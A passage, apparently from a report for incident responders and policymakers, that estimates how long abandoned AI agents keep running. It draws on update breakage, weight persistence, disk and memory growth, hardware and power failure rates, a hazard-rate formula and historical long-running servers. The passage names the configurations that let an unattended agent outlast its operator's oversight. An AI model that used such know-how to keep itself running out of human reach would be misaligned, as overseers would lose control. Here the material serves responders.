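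An automatic driver update can do the same damage without a rebuild. In December 2025, Arch Linux, an operating system that continually updates to the newest software, moved to version 590 of the NVIDIA driver. Arch Linux's *NVIDIA 590 driver drops Pascal and lower support* warned that the driver would fail to load on Pascal and older cards, and told their owners to replace it by hand with a 580 version. The update left some users with broken systems, according to It's FOSS's *If You Have an Older NVIDIA GPU on Arch Linux*. A self-hosted agent that ran on a GTX 1080, a Pascal card, and installed updates every night would have lost the use of its graphics card that month.

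### Why downloaded weights have no retirement date

A weight file on a local disk is data that the inference program reads without contacting the model's maker, so the maker can't retire it. The maker can delete the public download or change the licence for future users, but neither affects a copy that someone already has.

Meta's first LLaMA models came out in February 2023, a month before GPT-4. OpenAI retired the first version of GPT-4 in March 2026, but the LLaMA weights still work. PhilLovesCats explains in *LLaMA 1 65B GGUF* that the old files had become hard to use with modern tools, and offers the largest model in the current format. Only people with new software need the conversion, since a computer that has had the original files and a matching program since 2023 can still use them.

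An agent can lose this advantage if it has to download its weights again. This can happen when a fresh container has no permanent storage, or when a clean-up program deletes the folder where a library keeps downloaded models. The agent then depends on the download address still working. An investigator can check where the weight file is stored and whether it has survived past restarts.

The model's training data goes out of date. A model from 2023 has no training data about many of the people and events in today's news, so an agent that uses it to summarise the news may get worse at the job even though its software behaves exactly as before.

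### Full disks, growing databases and memory leaks

A frozen program can still break itself, because running it leaves things behind. The most common example is a disk that fills up with logs, saved pages or old backups. How long this takes is easy to estimate from the free space and the amount the agent writes in each run:

| Written per hourly run | Per year | Time to fill 10 GB |
|---|---|---|
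| 50 KB of log text | 0.4 GB | 23 years |
| 1 MB of saved pages | 8.8 GB | 14 months |
| 5 MB of screenshots | 44 GB | 12 weeks |

Logs can grow much faster after another part fails. An agent that normally logs one line per run may write a full error report every few seconds once its model or a tool stops responding. Most Linux systems limit their own logs by deleting the oldest entries, but Docker by default keeps everything a container prints in a file with no maximum size.

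When the disk is full, the agent may fail in confusing ways. If the hourly news script can't save which stories it has covered, it may post the same ones every hour. It may also be unable to log the error, so the last entry an investigator finds can be old. Freeing some space often gets the agent working again, and an automatic clean-up can do this without anyone intending it.

Databases and memory files can cause problems before they fill the disk. Searches take longer as a database grows, and an hourly job that needs 70 minutes will overlap with the next one. An agent that adds its notes to every prompt can also exceed its model's input limit. If it writes 200 tokens of notes per run and its model accepts 200,000 tokens, the notes alone will exceed the limit after 1,000 runs, or about six weeks of hourly runs. Many agent programs shorten or summarise old notes to prevent this.

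A program with a memory leak keeps reserving working memory and never releases it. If it leaks 1 MB an hour on a machine with 4 GB to spare, the memory runs out after about five and a half months. Linux then usually kills a large process to free some, and that process may be the agent or its inference program. The hourly news script's own leaks don't build up because it exits after each run, which frees all its memory. An agent that runs continuously needs a supervisor, a small program that restarts it when it stops.

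If a supervisor restarts the agent, a leak may cause only a short interruption every few months. But if the agent reinstalls its libraries whenever it starts, each restart could install a new version of an unpinned library that breaks it.

### Automatic updates or none

An abandoned machine that doesn't update itself is more reliable but less secure, because it keeps a combination of software that is known to work along with every flaw that people discover later. OSV, a public database of software flaws, lists several in llama.cpp. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* describes one in which carefully written text could corrupt the program's memory while the program was splitting the text into tokens. An agent that reads web pages passes strangers' text to its model, so an attacker might not need any other access to the machine. The developers have fixed this flaw, but only machines that update get the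 fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) describes another flaw, published in September, that lets a faulty weight file crash older versions, but it hardly matters to an agent that always loads the same file.

People who maintain their machines are usually advised to update quickly. In March 2024, after researchers found flaws in how llama.cpp read weight files, Willison's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* advised upgrading any copy more than a month old. An abandoned machine that is no longer updated will soon be years behind that standard. Outdated software doesn't stop the agent by itself, and a machine that accepts no outside connections may never be attacked. An intruder may shut the agent down, slow it by using the chip for their own purposes, or keep it running with different instructions.

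Most machines fall between the two policies. Ubuntu's server edition, for example, installs security fixes for the operating system automatically but normally stays on the same major version of each program. It doesn't update libraries installed with pip or a copy of llama.cpp that the operator built. The free fixes end about five years after a long-term version is released, and the machine is then frozen. By default, Ubuntu also doesn't restart the machine after an update, so a new kernel may sit unused on the disk for a year or more. If the machine then fails to start properly after a power cut, the cause may be an update installed many months earlier.

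The table gives rough yearly chances that a self-hosted agent will stop because of a change to its own software. They exclude full disks and leaks, which an investigator can calculate for the particular machine, as well as attacks and hardware breakdown.

| Policy | How to recognise it | Starting estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | No update timer, and a stored image or libraries on disk | Below 1% | 0–2% |
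| Security fixes for the operating system only | Recent system updates, old libraries | 3% | 1–10% |
| Rebuilds from a recipe at each restart | A start-up script that installs libraries | 15% | 5–30% |
| Installs the newest version of everything | Recent versions of the driver, libraries and inference program | 30% | 10–60% |

Only the third row is based on measurements, and it assumes at least one restart a year. The last row is a judgement based on how often llama.cpp and NVIDIA's drivers have broken older set-ups, and the figure should be higher for a machine with an old graphics card. Parts of an agent can have different update policies, such as a frozen inference program on an operating system that updates itself, and the part that changes most usually determines how long the agent's software lasts.

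## Hardware failure and power loss

Even if its software never changes, a self-hosted agent will eventually stop because part of its computer breaks, or because the power fails and the computer doesn't restart. Most published failure rates come from data centers, where staff keep machines cool and replace bad parts. These rates give a rough idea of the risk at home, where a power cut can be more dangerous to an agent than the failure of any single part.

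### Hard drives and solid-state drives

The cloud storage company Backblaze publishes failure figures for its drives every quarter. In *Q2 2026 Drive Stats*, Doyle (2026) reports 1,498 failures among 354,415 hard drives from April to June 2026. The drives ran for a combined 31,553,350 days, or about 86,400 years. This gives an annualized failure rate (AFR) of 1.73%, or about 1.7 failures per 100 drives per year of operation.

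That was Backblaze's highest quarterly rate in a while. Its *Drive Stats* page gives 1.36% for 2025 and 1.39% for the company's whole record. The rate varies widely between models. One 12-terabyte HGST model, on average seven years old, had an AFR of 7.63%, while an 8-terabyte Seagate model with an average age of nine and a half years had an AFR of 2.46%. Looking up a drive's model number in these tables is therefore more useful to an investigator than knowing its age alone.

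Many home machines use solid-state drives (SSDs), which have no moving parts. Backblaze's *The SSD Edition* (2023) covers 3,144 SSDs that start the company's servers and store their logs, a job fairly similar to running a small agent. Their annualized failure rate from late 2018 to mid-2023 was 0.90%, but the drives were only 25 months old on average, so the figure is weak evidence about old SSDs. TechRadar's *Looking for a boot drive?* reports an earlier Backblaze comparison of drives in the same role, where 3.55% of hard drives failed beyond the fifth year of use, compared with 0.92% of SSDs.

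### The bathtub curve

Engineers often use a bathtub curve to describe how failure rates change with age. The rate is high at first because some units have manufacturing defects, then low and fairly constant, and finally high again as parts wear out.

Backblaze's *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* compares failure rates for the company's drives in 2013, 2021 and 2025. In 2013, the rate peaked at 13.73% for drives aged three years and three months. The peak was 14.24% at seven years and nine months in 2021, and 4.25% at ten years and three months in 2025. Drives in their first year now fail at about 1.3% a year, so the early peak in failures has almost disappeared. A constant hazard rate is therefore a reasonable approximation for a modern hard drive's first several years.

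These figures may not apply to a machine in a cupboard. Backblaze sometimes removes old drives that still work, so its figures can understate the effects of wear, whereas an abandoned drive runs until it fails. The company also recommends good ventilation and a stable temperature, and a cupboard may offer neither. However, an hourly script reads and writes far less than a storage server. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these differences.

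### Graphics processors

Most self-hosted agents run their model on a graphics processor, or GPU. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training, and attributes 148 of them to faulty GPUs. The cluster had 16,384 GPUs, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey of training systems. The yearly rate follows in three steps:

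1. 16,384 GPUs × 54 days = 884,736 GPU-days
2. 884,736 ÷ 365 = 2,424 GPU-years
3. 148 ÷ 2,424 = 0.061, or about 6.1% a year

Adding the 72 interruptions caused by the GPUs' built-in memory raises the rate to 9.1%. The 6.1% is based on 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and may be slightly too high, because the paper also gives their share of the interruptions as 30.1%, which would be 126. But the listed counts add up to the total of 419 only with 148.

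For light use, even the lower rate is probably an overestimate. Training keeps GPUs hot and busy around the clock, while an agent that runs hourly might use its GPU for only two minutes at a time. A single faulty GPU can also stop an entire training job, so the count may include brief faults that a reset would clear. After such a fault, an hourly agent might miss one run and work normally in the next.

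Other records give a wide range of rates. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a later Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses nearly seven years of data from the supercomputer Titan, in which 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs had at least one serious failure. The survey of training systems reports one or two GPU failures a week on the 384 GPUs that trained the language model BLOOM. The table converts these figures to yearly rates, assuming eight GPUs per server for the later Meta job.

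| Record | GPUs | Failures per GPU per year |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM training | 384 | 14–27% |
| Llama 3 training | 16,384 | 6%, or 9% with GPU memory |
| Later Meta training | About 32,000 | 0.8%, or 3.2% with GPU memory |
| Titan | 19,319 | At least 3% |

The low figures for the later Meta job partly reflect the company's efforts to isolate faulty GPUs, which nobody does for an abandoned machine. The figures are also uncertain, since Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, which implies nearly three times as many interruptions per GPU as in the smaller job.

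Many GPU failures need only a reset or reboot. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 GPUs in the University of Illinois's Delta system over 855 days. Errors in one control processor on the GPU almost always left the GPU unusable until staff rebooted the server. One memory error lasted 17 days because no monitoring triggered a reset. On an abandoned machine, such an error could last until the next power cut, which might fix it by forcing a restart.

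A faulty GPU can also produce wrong results without stopping. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. An abandoned agent running on such a GPU might keep posting garbled summaries.

Failures are hard to predict from a GPU's recent behaviour, but some machines are much more likely to fail than others. *Don't Predict, Prioritize* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2026) ranked the machines in a large cluster by failure history, and the top 5% accounted for 64% of later failures. An abandoned machine with repeated GPU errors in its log therefore probably has a well above average risk of failure.

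### Memory, power supplies and fans

Figures for the remaining parts are much less reliable. Meta's Llama 3 record lists three interruptions from power supplies and two from system memory, the main memory outside the GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, those are rates of about 1% and 0.7% per server per year. In the later Meta job, system memory and cooling each caused two interruptions, or about 0.25% per server per year.

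Power supplies and fans must fail more often than this, because servers usually have spares that take over without an interruption. A home computer typically has only one power supply, so the agent stops when that breaks. If a fan fails, the processor usually slows down to avoid overheating, and the agent could keep running but take too long to finish its tasks. The processor may eventually switch off.

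### How often the power fails

US electricity customers lost power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025). Hurricanes and other major events caused nearly nine of those hours. In the previous decade, major events caused an average of nearly four hours of outages a year, and other outages usually add about two, Utility Dive (2025) reported.

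Puerto Rico's grid is much less reliable. Customers there lost power for 36 hours in 2025, not counting major events, according to EIA's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events*. The average for 2021 to 2025 was 29 hours a year.

For an abandoned agent, the number of outages matters more than their length, because the machine has to restart after each one. Electricity Forum's *U.S. Residents Averaged Fewer Power Outages in 2022* gives an average of 1.4 outages per US customer in 2022. If outages came at random at that rate, about 75% of machines would have at least one within a year and 94% within two. The true shares are probably lower, since some areas have many outages and others have almost none. But the official duration figures exclude momentary interruptions, and even a brief one can switch off a computer that has no battery.

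### Whether the agent comes back

An outage ends an agent only if the machine or its program doesn't restart. This depends mainly on four things:

| What matters | The agent returns if | The agent stays off if |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware setting | The machine turns on when power returns | The machine waits for someone to press the button |
| Disk encryption | The machine unlocks its disk automatically | The machine waits for a passphrase |
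| Files | The system repairs any damage at start-up | A damaged file blocks the system or the agent |
| Service manager | It starts the agent with the machine | The operator used to start the agent by hand |

Many desktop computers stay off after a power cut because of a default setting in their firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system. A laptop can keep running if the outage is shorter than its battery life.

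The service manager is the operating system's supervisor for background programs. On most Linux systems this is systemd, which by default stops restarting a program after five starts within ten seconds. If the agent exits whenever it has no internet connection, it can reach that limit before the router has finished restarting. The hourly news script doesn't have this problem, because cron starts it again the next hour.

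If the firmware leaves the machine off after power returns, the first outage ends the agent. At 1.4 outages a year, half of such agents would stop within about six months. If the machine and the agent restart successfully 97% of the time, the risk that an outage ends the agent is about 4% a year.

An investigator with access to the system log can check whether the agent restarted after earlier power cuts without anyone logging in. If it did, it will probably do so again. If the machine has run for years without a restart, there is no such evidence.

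### Loss of the internet connection

Most internet outages only interrupt the agent's work. A self-hosted model still runs, but the agent can't read web pages or post messages until the connection returns. If the agent retries on a schedule, it then resumes by itself.

An agent can also lose its internet connection permanently. The internet provider may replace an old copper line with fibre, which requires someone to install new equipment, or a person in the house may change the Wi-Fi password. If the agent's public address changes, other programs may no longer be able to reach it, but this doesn't affect an agent that only makes outgoing connections.

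### Rented servers

A rented server is usually a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a larger physical machine called a host. Data centers have backup power, and the provider replaces broken hosts. Automation handles much of this work. Meta's Llama 3 training run, for example, needed significant manual intervention only three times.

Providers also reboot or replace hosts for maintenance, and the effect on an agent depends on the provider and the type of server. Google can move most virtual machines to another host while they are running, but it has to stop those with GPUs and, by default, restarts them afterwards. When Amazon's AWS retires a host, it stops the virtual machines whose disks are on separate storage, and the customer has to start them again. An abandoned agent on one of these would stay off, even though its files were intact.

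Providers also eventually retire whole types of machine, as Microsoft has done with several older GPU types on Azure. But this can take years. According to the software engineer Sean Goedecke, AWS's chief executive said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, which NVIDIA began making in 2020.

### Yearly estimates

The table gives the estimated yearly risk for a home machine in the mainland United States that has an SSD and one GPU and is set to restart automatically. It excludes full disks and other software problems.

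| Cause | Chance of ending the agent within a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 1% | Backblaze's SSD data |
| GPU | 2% | Judgement, based on the training records |
| Other parts | 3% | Judgement |
| Failed restart | 4% | 1.4 outages a year, with a 3% failure rate each |
| Permanent loss of internet | 2% | Judgement |
| Total | 12% | Range 5–30% |

At a yearly risk of 12%, the half-life is about five and a half years. The risk for a new machine with battery backup is near the bottom of the range, and the risk for an old one in a hot cupboard is near the top. If the machine doesn't turn itself back on after a power cut, the range doesn't apply, and the yearly risk is about 75%.

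For an agent on a cloud server, a reasonable starting estimate is a 3% chance each year that it stops and doesn't restart on its own, with a range of 1% to 10%. The 3% combines a 2% chance that the agent doesn't come back after a reboot, assuming about one reboot a year, and a 1% chance that the provider stops the server and leaves the customer to restart it. These figures are judgements, and the risk is higher for servers with GPUs and for older server types.

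## Combining the limits into a lifespan estimate

An agent stops working as soon as any part it needs fails, so its expected life is shorter than that of any single part. Combining the fixed end dates with the yearly failure rates from the earlier sections gives a median life of nine or ten months for an agent that needs three outside tools and a website login, whether its model is hosted or self-hosted. If it uses a new hosted model, one of the tools or the login will probably fail before the provider retires the model.

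### The procedure

1. List everything the agent can't do without. Leave out parts whose loss would only reduce its output.
2. Mark each item as a fixed end date or a random failure.
3. Give each fixed item a date or range of dates, and each random item a yearly chance of loss.
4. Combine them with the formula below.
5. Change one figure at a time to its lowest and highest plausible value, to see which matters most.

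The estimate runs from today, not from the day the operator set up the agent, so an investigator should first check that every part still works. A directory entry is poor evidence that it does. Wang and colleagues found 86 MCP endpoints that gave a usable reply in October 2026 but not in November, and the official registry still listed 78 of them at the same address.

### The formula

Let h1, h2 and so on be the yearly hazard rates of the parts, and D the first fixed end date. If the agent needs every part and the parts fail independently, its chance S(t) of still working after t years is:

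```
S(t) = exp(−(h1 + h2 + … + hn) × t)     before D
S(t) = 0                                from D onwards
```

The hazard rates are added together and multiplied by the elapsed time, and the chance that the agent is still working is the exponential of minus the result. After the first fixed end date, that chance is zero.

NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* treats the possible causes of failure as independent and assumes that the first to occur stops the system. The chance that the system is still working is therefore the product of the chances that each cause has not yet occurred, which means that the system's hazard rate is the sum of the hazard rates for each cause.

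A yearly loss p must be converted to a hazard rate, h = −ln(1 − p), before it is added to others. A loss of 10% a year becomes 0.105, and a loss of 30% becomes 0.357. For three tools at 10% and one login at 30%, the hazard rates sum to 0.673. The chance that all four still work after a year is exp(−0.673), or 51%, the same as 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7.

The median life is 0.693 divided by the summed hazard, or just over a year here, unless a fixed end date comes sooner. Auburn University's course notes, *INSY 7380 Reference*, give the average life as 1 divided by the summed hazard, which works out to about 18 months here. A few long-lived agents pull the average up, so the median is the better guide to a single agent.

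### A hosted agent with three tools and a login

Suppose an operator sets up an agent on December 1, 2026, and then disappears. The agent runs on a rented server, uses GPT-6.2 Sol as its model, calls three commercial web APIs and logs in to one website. Its keys have no expiry date, and the operator's accounts stay open.

| Part | Yearly loss | Hazard | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tools | 10% each | 0.316 | Midway between the estimates for paid and free APIs |
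| Website login | 30% | 0.357 | Judgement |
| Rented server | 3% | 0.030 | Estimate for cloud servers |
| Software | 3% | 0.030 | Estimate for a machine that installs only security fixes |
| Full disk, memory leaks and similar | 8% | 0.083 | Judgement |
| Total | | 0.82 | |

The 30% figure for the login is the least reliable. It is lower than the 48% a year for fixed selectors on popular home pages, but it also has to account for login checks.

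The median life is about ten months, which puts the likely failure in early October 2027. OpenAI will probably retire the model between March and August 2028. If it does so after 18 months, 71% of such agents will already have failed from other causes.

If the agents used Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic will probably retire about a year after the set-up date, 44% would still be working when the model was retired. If they used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has six weeks left before retirement, 91% would still be working at that point, and those would all stop at the same time.

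An investigator who doesn't know which model an agent uses has to substitute a typical lifespan for the retirement date. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examined 141 dated versions of text models and found a median of 16 months from release to shutdown. By provider, the medians were 18 months for OpenAI, 16 for Anthropic, 11 for Mistral and 10 for Google. The calculation includes versions still in service, which avoids the bias of counting only retired models. An operator who chose a typical model six months after its release would have had roughly ten months left. In that case, retirement and random failure are about equally likely to come first.

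### The same job on a home machine

A self-hosted agent that only sorts files on its own disk has a much smaller sum. Hardware and power failures contribute 0.105, from a yearly loss of 10% (the earlier 12% minus the 2% for losing the internet connection, which this agent doesn't need). Software adds 0.030, and full disks and leaks add 0.083. The total is 0.22, which gives a median life of a little over three years.

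If this machine takes over the hosted agent's job, it needs the internet connection, the three tools and the login. The hazard then rises to 0.91 and the median lifespan falls to about nine months. This is slightly shorter than the hosted agent's ten months because a home computer is more likely than a rented server to stop for good.

The table adds the outside dependencies step by step, with each tool at 10% a year and the hosted model retired after 18 months.

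| Needed from outside, apart from the model | Hosted: median life | Self-hosted: median life | Self-hosted: still working after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 months | 38 months | 52% |
| One tool | 18 months | 24 months | 36% |
| Three tools | 18 months | 15 months | 19% |
| Three tools and a login | 10 months | 9 months | 6% |

Running one's own model removes only the retirement date, so at these rates a self-hosted agent has a longer median lifespan than a hosted one only if it needs no more than about two outside tools. However, the last column shows that some self-hosted agents keep working for years even with several tools, while no hosted agent in the table works after 18 months without a redirect or a fallback.

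### Which figure matters most

For the hosted agent with three tools and a login, changing one item at a time gives these medians:

| Item | Range tried | Median life |
|---|---|---|
| All three tools | 2% to 40% a year each | 15 to 4 months |
| Login | 10% to 60% a year | 15 to 6 months |
| Full disk, leaks and similar | 2% to 20% a year | 11 to 9 months |
| Server | 1% to 10% a year | 10 to 9 months |
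| Model retirement | After 15 to 21 months | 10 months throughout |

An investigator with limited time should therefore check the tools and the login first, including whether the tools are paid services or hobby projects and whether the site has ever asked the agent for a login code. A more exact retirement date for the model wouldn't change the median lifespan, although it would change how many agents last past the first year. The date matters more for an agent that needs little except its model, or whose model has only weeks left.

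For the self-hosted file sorter, hardware matters most. The median lifespan is about four years if 5% of machines are lost each year and about a year and a half if 30% are. Whether the machine is set to restart after a power cut matters more than this whole range. If it stays off, the median falls to about five months.

These figures are rough. Even for electronic equipment, where engineers have collected failure rates for decades, the standard methods of combining those rates often give results that differ by more than a factor of two for the same system. An estimate of ten months for an agent is best read as probably between four months and a year and a half.

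### When one event breaks several parts

The formula treats failures as independent, but parts often share a host, a provider or an account. Wang and colleagues, for example, lost MCP endpoints because of one faulty host.

If the agent needs all of its parts, shared causes of failure make it last longer than the formula predicts. Suppose the three tools in the example belong to one company and would all close together. They then count as one item at 10%, and the median rises from ten months to almost 14. If the tools share only some risks, the shared event can be a separate item on the list, and each tool keeps a lower rate for its own risks.

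Shared causes also make the rates themselves less certain. Wang and colleagues found that 73% of endpoints supported only the old MCP version in November. The 95% interval was 69% to 76% when they counted each endpoint as a separate observation, but 59% to 82% when they grouped endpoints by domain.

### When failure rates fall with age

A high failure rate among new services can't simply be projected forward. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of MCP servers on the open internet, found that 193 of 464 servers (41.6%) had become unreachable after about three days. At that rate, fewer than one in 200 would be left after a month. Yet in Wang and colleagues' sample, excluding the one faulty host, 93% of the usable endpoints were still usable after a month. The samples differ because one came from an internet scan and the other from a registry, and many of the scanned servers were probably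 never meant to last.

Registry entries also change less often as they age. Among servers that Bharti could follow from their first week to their tenth, the rate fell from 20.2 to 6.9 changes per 1,000 servers per day.

A group's failure rate may fall only because its members differ, as in the mixed groups described earlier. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes the classic case, Frank Proschan's study of air-conditioning systems on 17 Boeing 720 aircraft. The pooled failure rate seemed to fall with time, although each aircraft's failures were consistent with a constant rate. According to *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026), survival figures for a whole group can't show whether its members differ or each member's risk falls with age.

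Whichever explanation is right, a forecast should use a lower yearly loss rate for long-established tools, though not for old hardware, which wears out. If all three tools in the example had a yearly loss of 5%, the median would rise from ten months to nearly 13.

### Substitutes and partial working

A substitute can keep the agent working after a part fails. In an example from NIST, a space probe's computer has an average life of 30 months and a 45% chance of surviving a two-year mission. If the probe also carries a spare computer that stays off until needed, the chance rises to 81%.

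A spare web service is less useful than a spare computer on a shelf, because whoever runs the service can close it before the agent needs it. This is like running both of the space probe's computers from the start, which gives a chance of about 70%. Even so, a good substitute removes most of the risk. If two interchangeable tools from unrelated companies each have a 10% chance of being lost within a year, the chance of losing both in that year is 1%.

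Fallback models often fail this test because they come from the same provider. Dong and colleagues note that providers typically discontinue entire model lines at once. For example, OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the last day for models including GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1 and o3-mini. An agent with o1 as its main model and o3-mini as its fallback would have lost both that day. Few projects have a second provider to fall back on. Of the migrations in Kim's study that named a new model, 16% added a second provider and 8% switched providers.

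The formula also assumes that losing any listed part stops the agent. If the agent needed only two of its three tools, the chance that it would still have enough of them after a year would be 97% instead of 73%, and the median life of the whole hosted agent would rise from ten months to more than 15. Whether an agent can work without one of its tools depends on the task. An agent that summarizes news can still do so with one source missing, but a booking agent has failed if it can't take payment.

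Silent changes can make the estimate too long, because the rates cover only failures that stop a part from working. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical requests to 59 MCP tools. Four gave significantly different responses after a day, and the same four did after 22 days. One of them was a weather forecast, which should change. Several servers had to be reinstalled between the two checks, and three more tools then behaved differently although their recorded versions were the same. An agent that depends on such a tool may stop doing its job long before its estimated lifespan ends. Self-repair would make the estimate too short, because a failure that the agent can fix doesn't permanently stop it.

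### One agent or 10,000

An incident responder usually has one agent to deal with, and a 3% chance that it will still work in five years may be small enough to ignore. A policymaker may be concerned with a whole population of agents, and if there are 10,000, the same 3% chance means that about 300 would still be working after five years.

The long-lived minority also makes an average hazard misleading. Suppose all 10,000 agents are self-hosted, but 9,000 need three tools and a login and have a hazard of 0.91, while the other 1,000 need only one tool and have a hazard of 0.34. The last row shows what would happen if all 10,000 had the average hazard of 0.86.

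| Agents still working after | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tools and a login (9,000 at the start) | 3,610 | 580 | 90 | 1 |
| One tool (1,000 at the start) | 710 | 360 | 180 | 30 |
| Both groups | 4,320 | 940 | 270 | 30 |
| 10,000 identical agents with the average hazard | 4,250 | 770 | 140 | 2 |

The average failure rate gives a good estimate of the number of surviving agents for the first year. After five years the estimate is about half the right number, and after ten years it is a very small fraction of it. By then nearly all the survivors are of the simpler kind. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) gives the general rule that the overall failure rate of two such groups falls towards the lower of their two rates.

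Real populations can be far more uneven than this. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet every day for a year for computers running Ollama, a program for self-hosting language models. They found 152,137 addresses, half of which appeared on five days or fewer. About 15,700 appeared on at least 90 days and 6,619 on at least 180. If every address had had the same constant hazard, with a half-life of five days, probably none would have lasted 90 days. An address can disappear while its machine keeps working, because a home connection can change its address and an owner can put the computer behind a firewall. Most of these machines may not have been running agents.

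Accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, show a similar pattern over a much shorter time. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) measured the time between the first and last action of 15,082 accounts. The median was two and a half minutes, but 23.6% of the accounts were active for at least a day and 13.1% for at least three days. Accounts that joined late had less time to be active before the data ended, so the true lifespans were longer. An account can also become inactive because its owner lost interest, even if nothing failed.

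Shared causes of failure mainly affect how predictable the number of survivors in a population is. If the 10,000 agents failed independently, the number left after five years would almost certainly be between 220 and 320. But if they all depended on the same tool, its closure could stop them all on the same day. Hosted agents that use the same model share this kind of risk, so a large population of them is likely to drop sharply each time a model is retired.

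### Which limit comes first

The table applies the same rates to five kinds of agent. The times are median lifespans from today unless they refer to a fixed date.

| Agent | Limit likely to come first | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly news agent on a new hosted model | Model retirement | 10 to 21 months after set-up |
| Hosted agent that needs three small MCP servers | Closure of one of the servers | About 6 months |
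| Agent that waits for incoming messages, with a certificate installed by hand | Expiry of the certificate | At most 200 days after issue |
| Self-hosted agent that logs in to one website | Redesign or login check | About 14 months |
| Self-hosted agent that sorts files on its own disk | Hardware failure or a failed restart | About 3 years |

The news agent is more likely to last until its model's retirement date than the hosted agent in the worked example, because it has no login and doesn't depend on any one news site. If its chat channel has a 5% chance of being lost each year, about three-quarters of such agents would still be working after 18 months.

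## What systems left running have done

The estimates imply that most abandoned agents will stop within a year or two and that a few simple ones will last much longer. Nobody has followed a group of abandoned agents long enough to test this. The nearest evidence comes from old computers and from malicious software that kept spreading after its makers abandoned it. Public records of AI agents cover only a few months and mostly measure something other than how long agents last.

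### Computers that ran for decades

The best-known case is a file server at a large financial company. It used NetWare 3.12, Novell's operating system for sharing files and printers in an office. It ran without a restart from September 1996 to March 2013, a total of 6,030 days according to TekRevue's *NetWare File Server Runs Continuously For More Than 16 Years*. It depended on little except electricity, and the company's central battery system kept it running through power cuts. Nobody seems to have repaired it. The person looking after it finally turned it off because the bearings in its two hard disks had become too noisy.

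The server ran for sixteen and a half years but did useful work for about eight of them at most. A reader's comment on Slashdot's *NetWare 3.12 Server Taken Down After 16 Years of Continuous Duty* (2013) quotes the server's keeper as writing that the system was "completely orphaned" in 2004 and that only the keeper's own laptop had connected to it since.

Claims of even longer runs need similar care. Slashdot's *Server Runs Continuously For 24 Years* (2017) describes a Stratus server that was due for retirement that April. One reader objected that the server had been restarted during those 24 years. Its owner had said only that it had never shut down because of a fault it couldn't handle.

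The story of a server that builders walled in has very weak support. The Register's *Missing Novell server discovered after four years* (2001), which took the story from the news site Techweb, reported that the University of North Carolina had lost track of a server for four years, then followed the network cable and found it behind a wall. Citizen (2016), in *Did a computer server get accidentally walled in*, asked a forum of sceptics about the story, and they traced it to a brief item that named no source. They also found that a computing director at the university had called it an urban legend about a month after it appeared, though the computer maker Sun Microsystems issued that statement. Bollinger (2002), a security analyst at the university, also called it a myth in *In search of the walled machine at UNC*. The reports don't explain what the server did or who repaired it, so the story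 shouldn't count as evidence.

Someone who worked on medical billing systems recalled finding a forgotten server under a desk in an unused office, still running after more than six years. The employee who had set it up without permission had retired four years earlier, and nobody else knew about it. Dust had stopped the fan in its power supply, which was too hot to touch. This is one person's recollection, but the server resembles an abandoned agent more closely than the famous cases do.

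The Amiga in Grand Rapids, Michigan, did useful work throughout, but people looked after it. This home computer switched boilers, fans and pumps on and off in 19 school buildings and monitored their temperatures by radio. The model, an Amiga 2000, came out in 1987, according to Dellinger's *A 1980s Commodore PC has controlled this school district's A/C*, so a local television report reposted in Megalextoria's *1980s computer controls GRPS heat and AC* (2015) was too early in dating the computer to the early 1980s.

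A high-school student wrote the Amiga's program, and the district still called the same person whenever there was a problem. By 2015, the computer was on its second mouse and third monitor, and the district was buying spare parts on eBay. For *Grand Rapids Amiga*, Lasser (2016) obtained the district's only document about the machine, a February 2013 invoice for a new hard drive. If the old drive had failed, an Amiga with nobody to replace it would have stopped then, after 26 years at most.

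The district did not replace the Amiga during building repairs in 2011 because it still worked. Replacing it would cost up to $2 million and depended on a $175 million bond, which voters approved in 2015, according to School News Network's *A like new school and a cooler one for Buchanan students* (2018). In spring 2016, the Amiga was still working and controlled the heating and cooling in all but one of the district's buildings. The district planned to retire it because there was money for a new system.

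### Why record uptimes mislead

Servers that fail after three years don't make the news, so the cases people hear about make long lives look common. To correct for this survivorship bias, an analyst has to ask how many machines could have set the record for running longest.

By the survival formula given earlier, about N × exp(−h × t) of N machines are left after t years, where h is the yearly hazard. If one machine is left after 16.5 years, then h = ln N / 16.5. The table converts that hazard into a yearly loss.

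| Servers at the start | Yearly loss that would leave one after 16.5 years |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 57% |

NetWare was very common in offices in the 1990s. If 100,000 of its servers had started in 1996 and half of those still running had stopped each year, one would have been left in 2013. The record is equally compatible with the much lower hazard of 0.22 a year estimated earlier for a self-hosted agent that sorts files. At that rate, about 2,700 servers would have been left, so a single survivor isn't enough to tell which estimate is closer.

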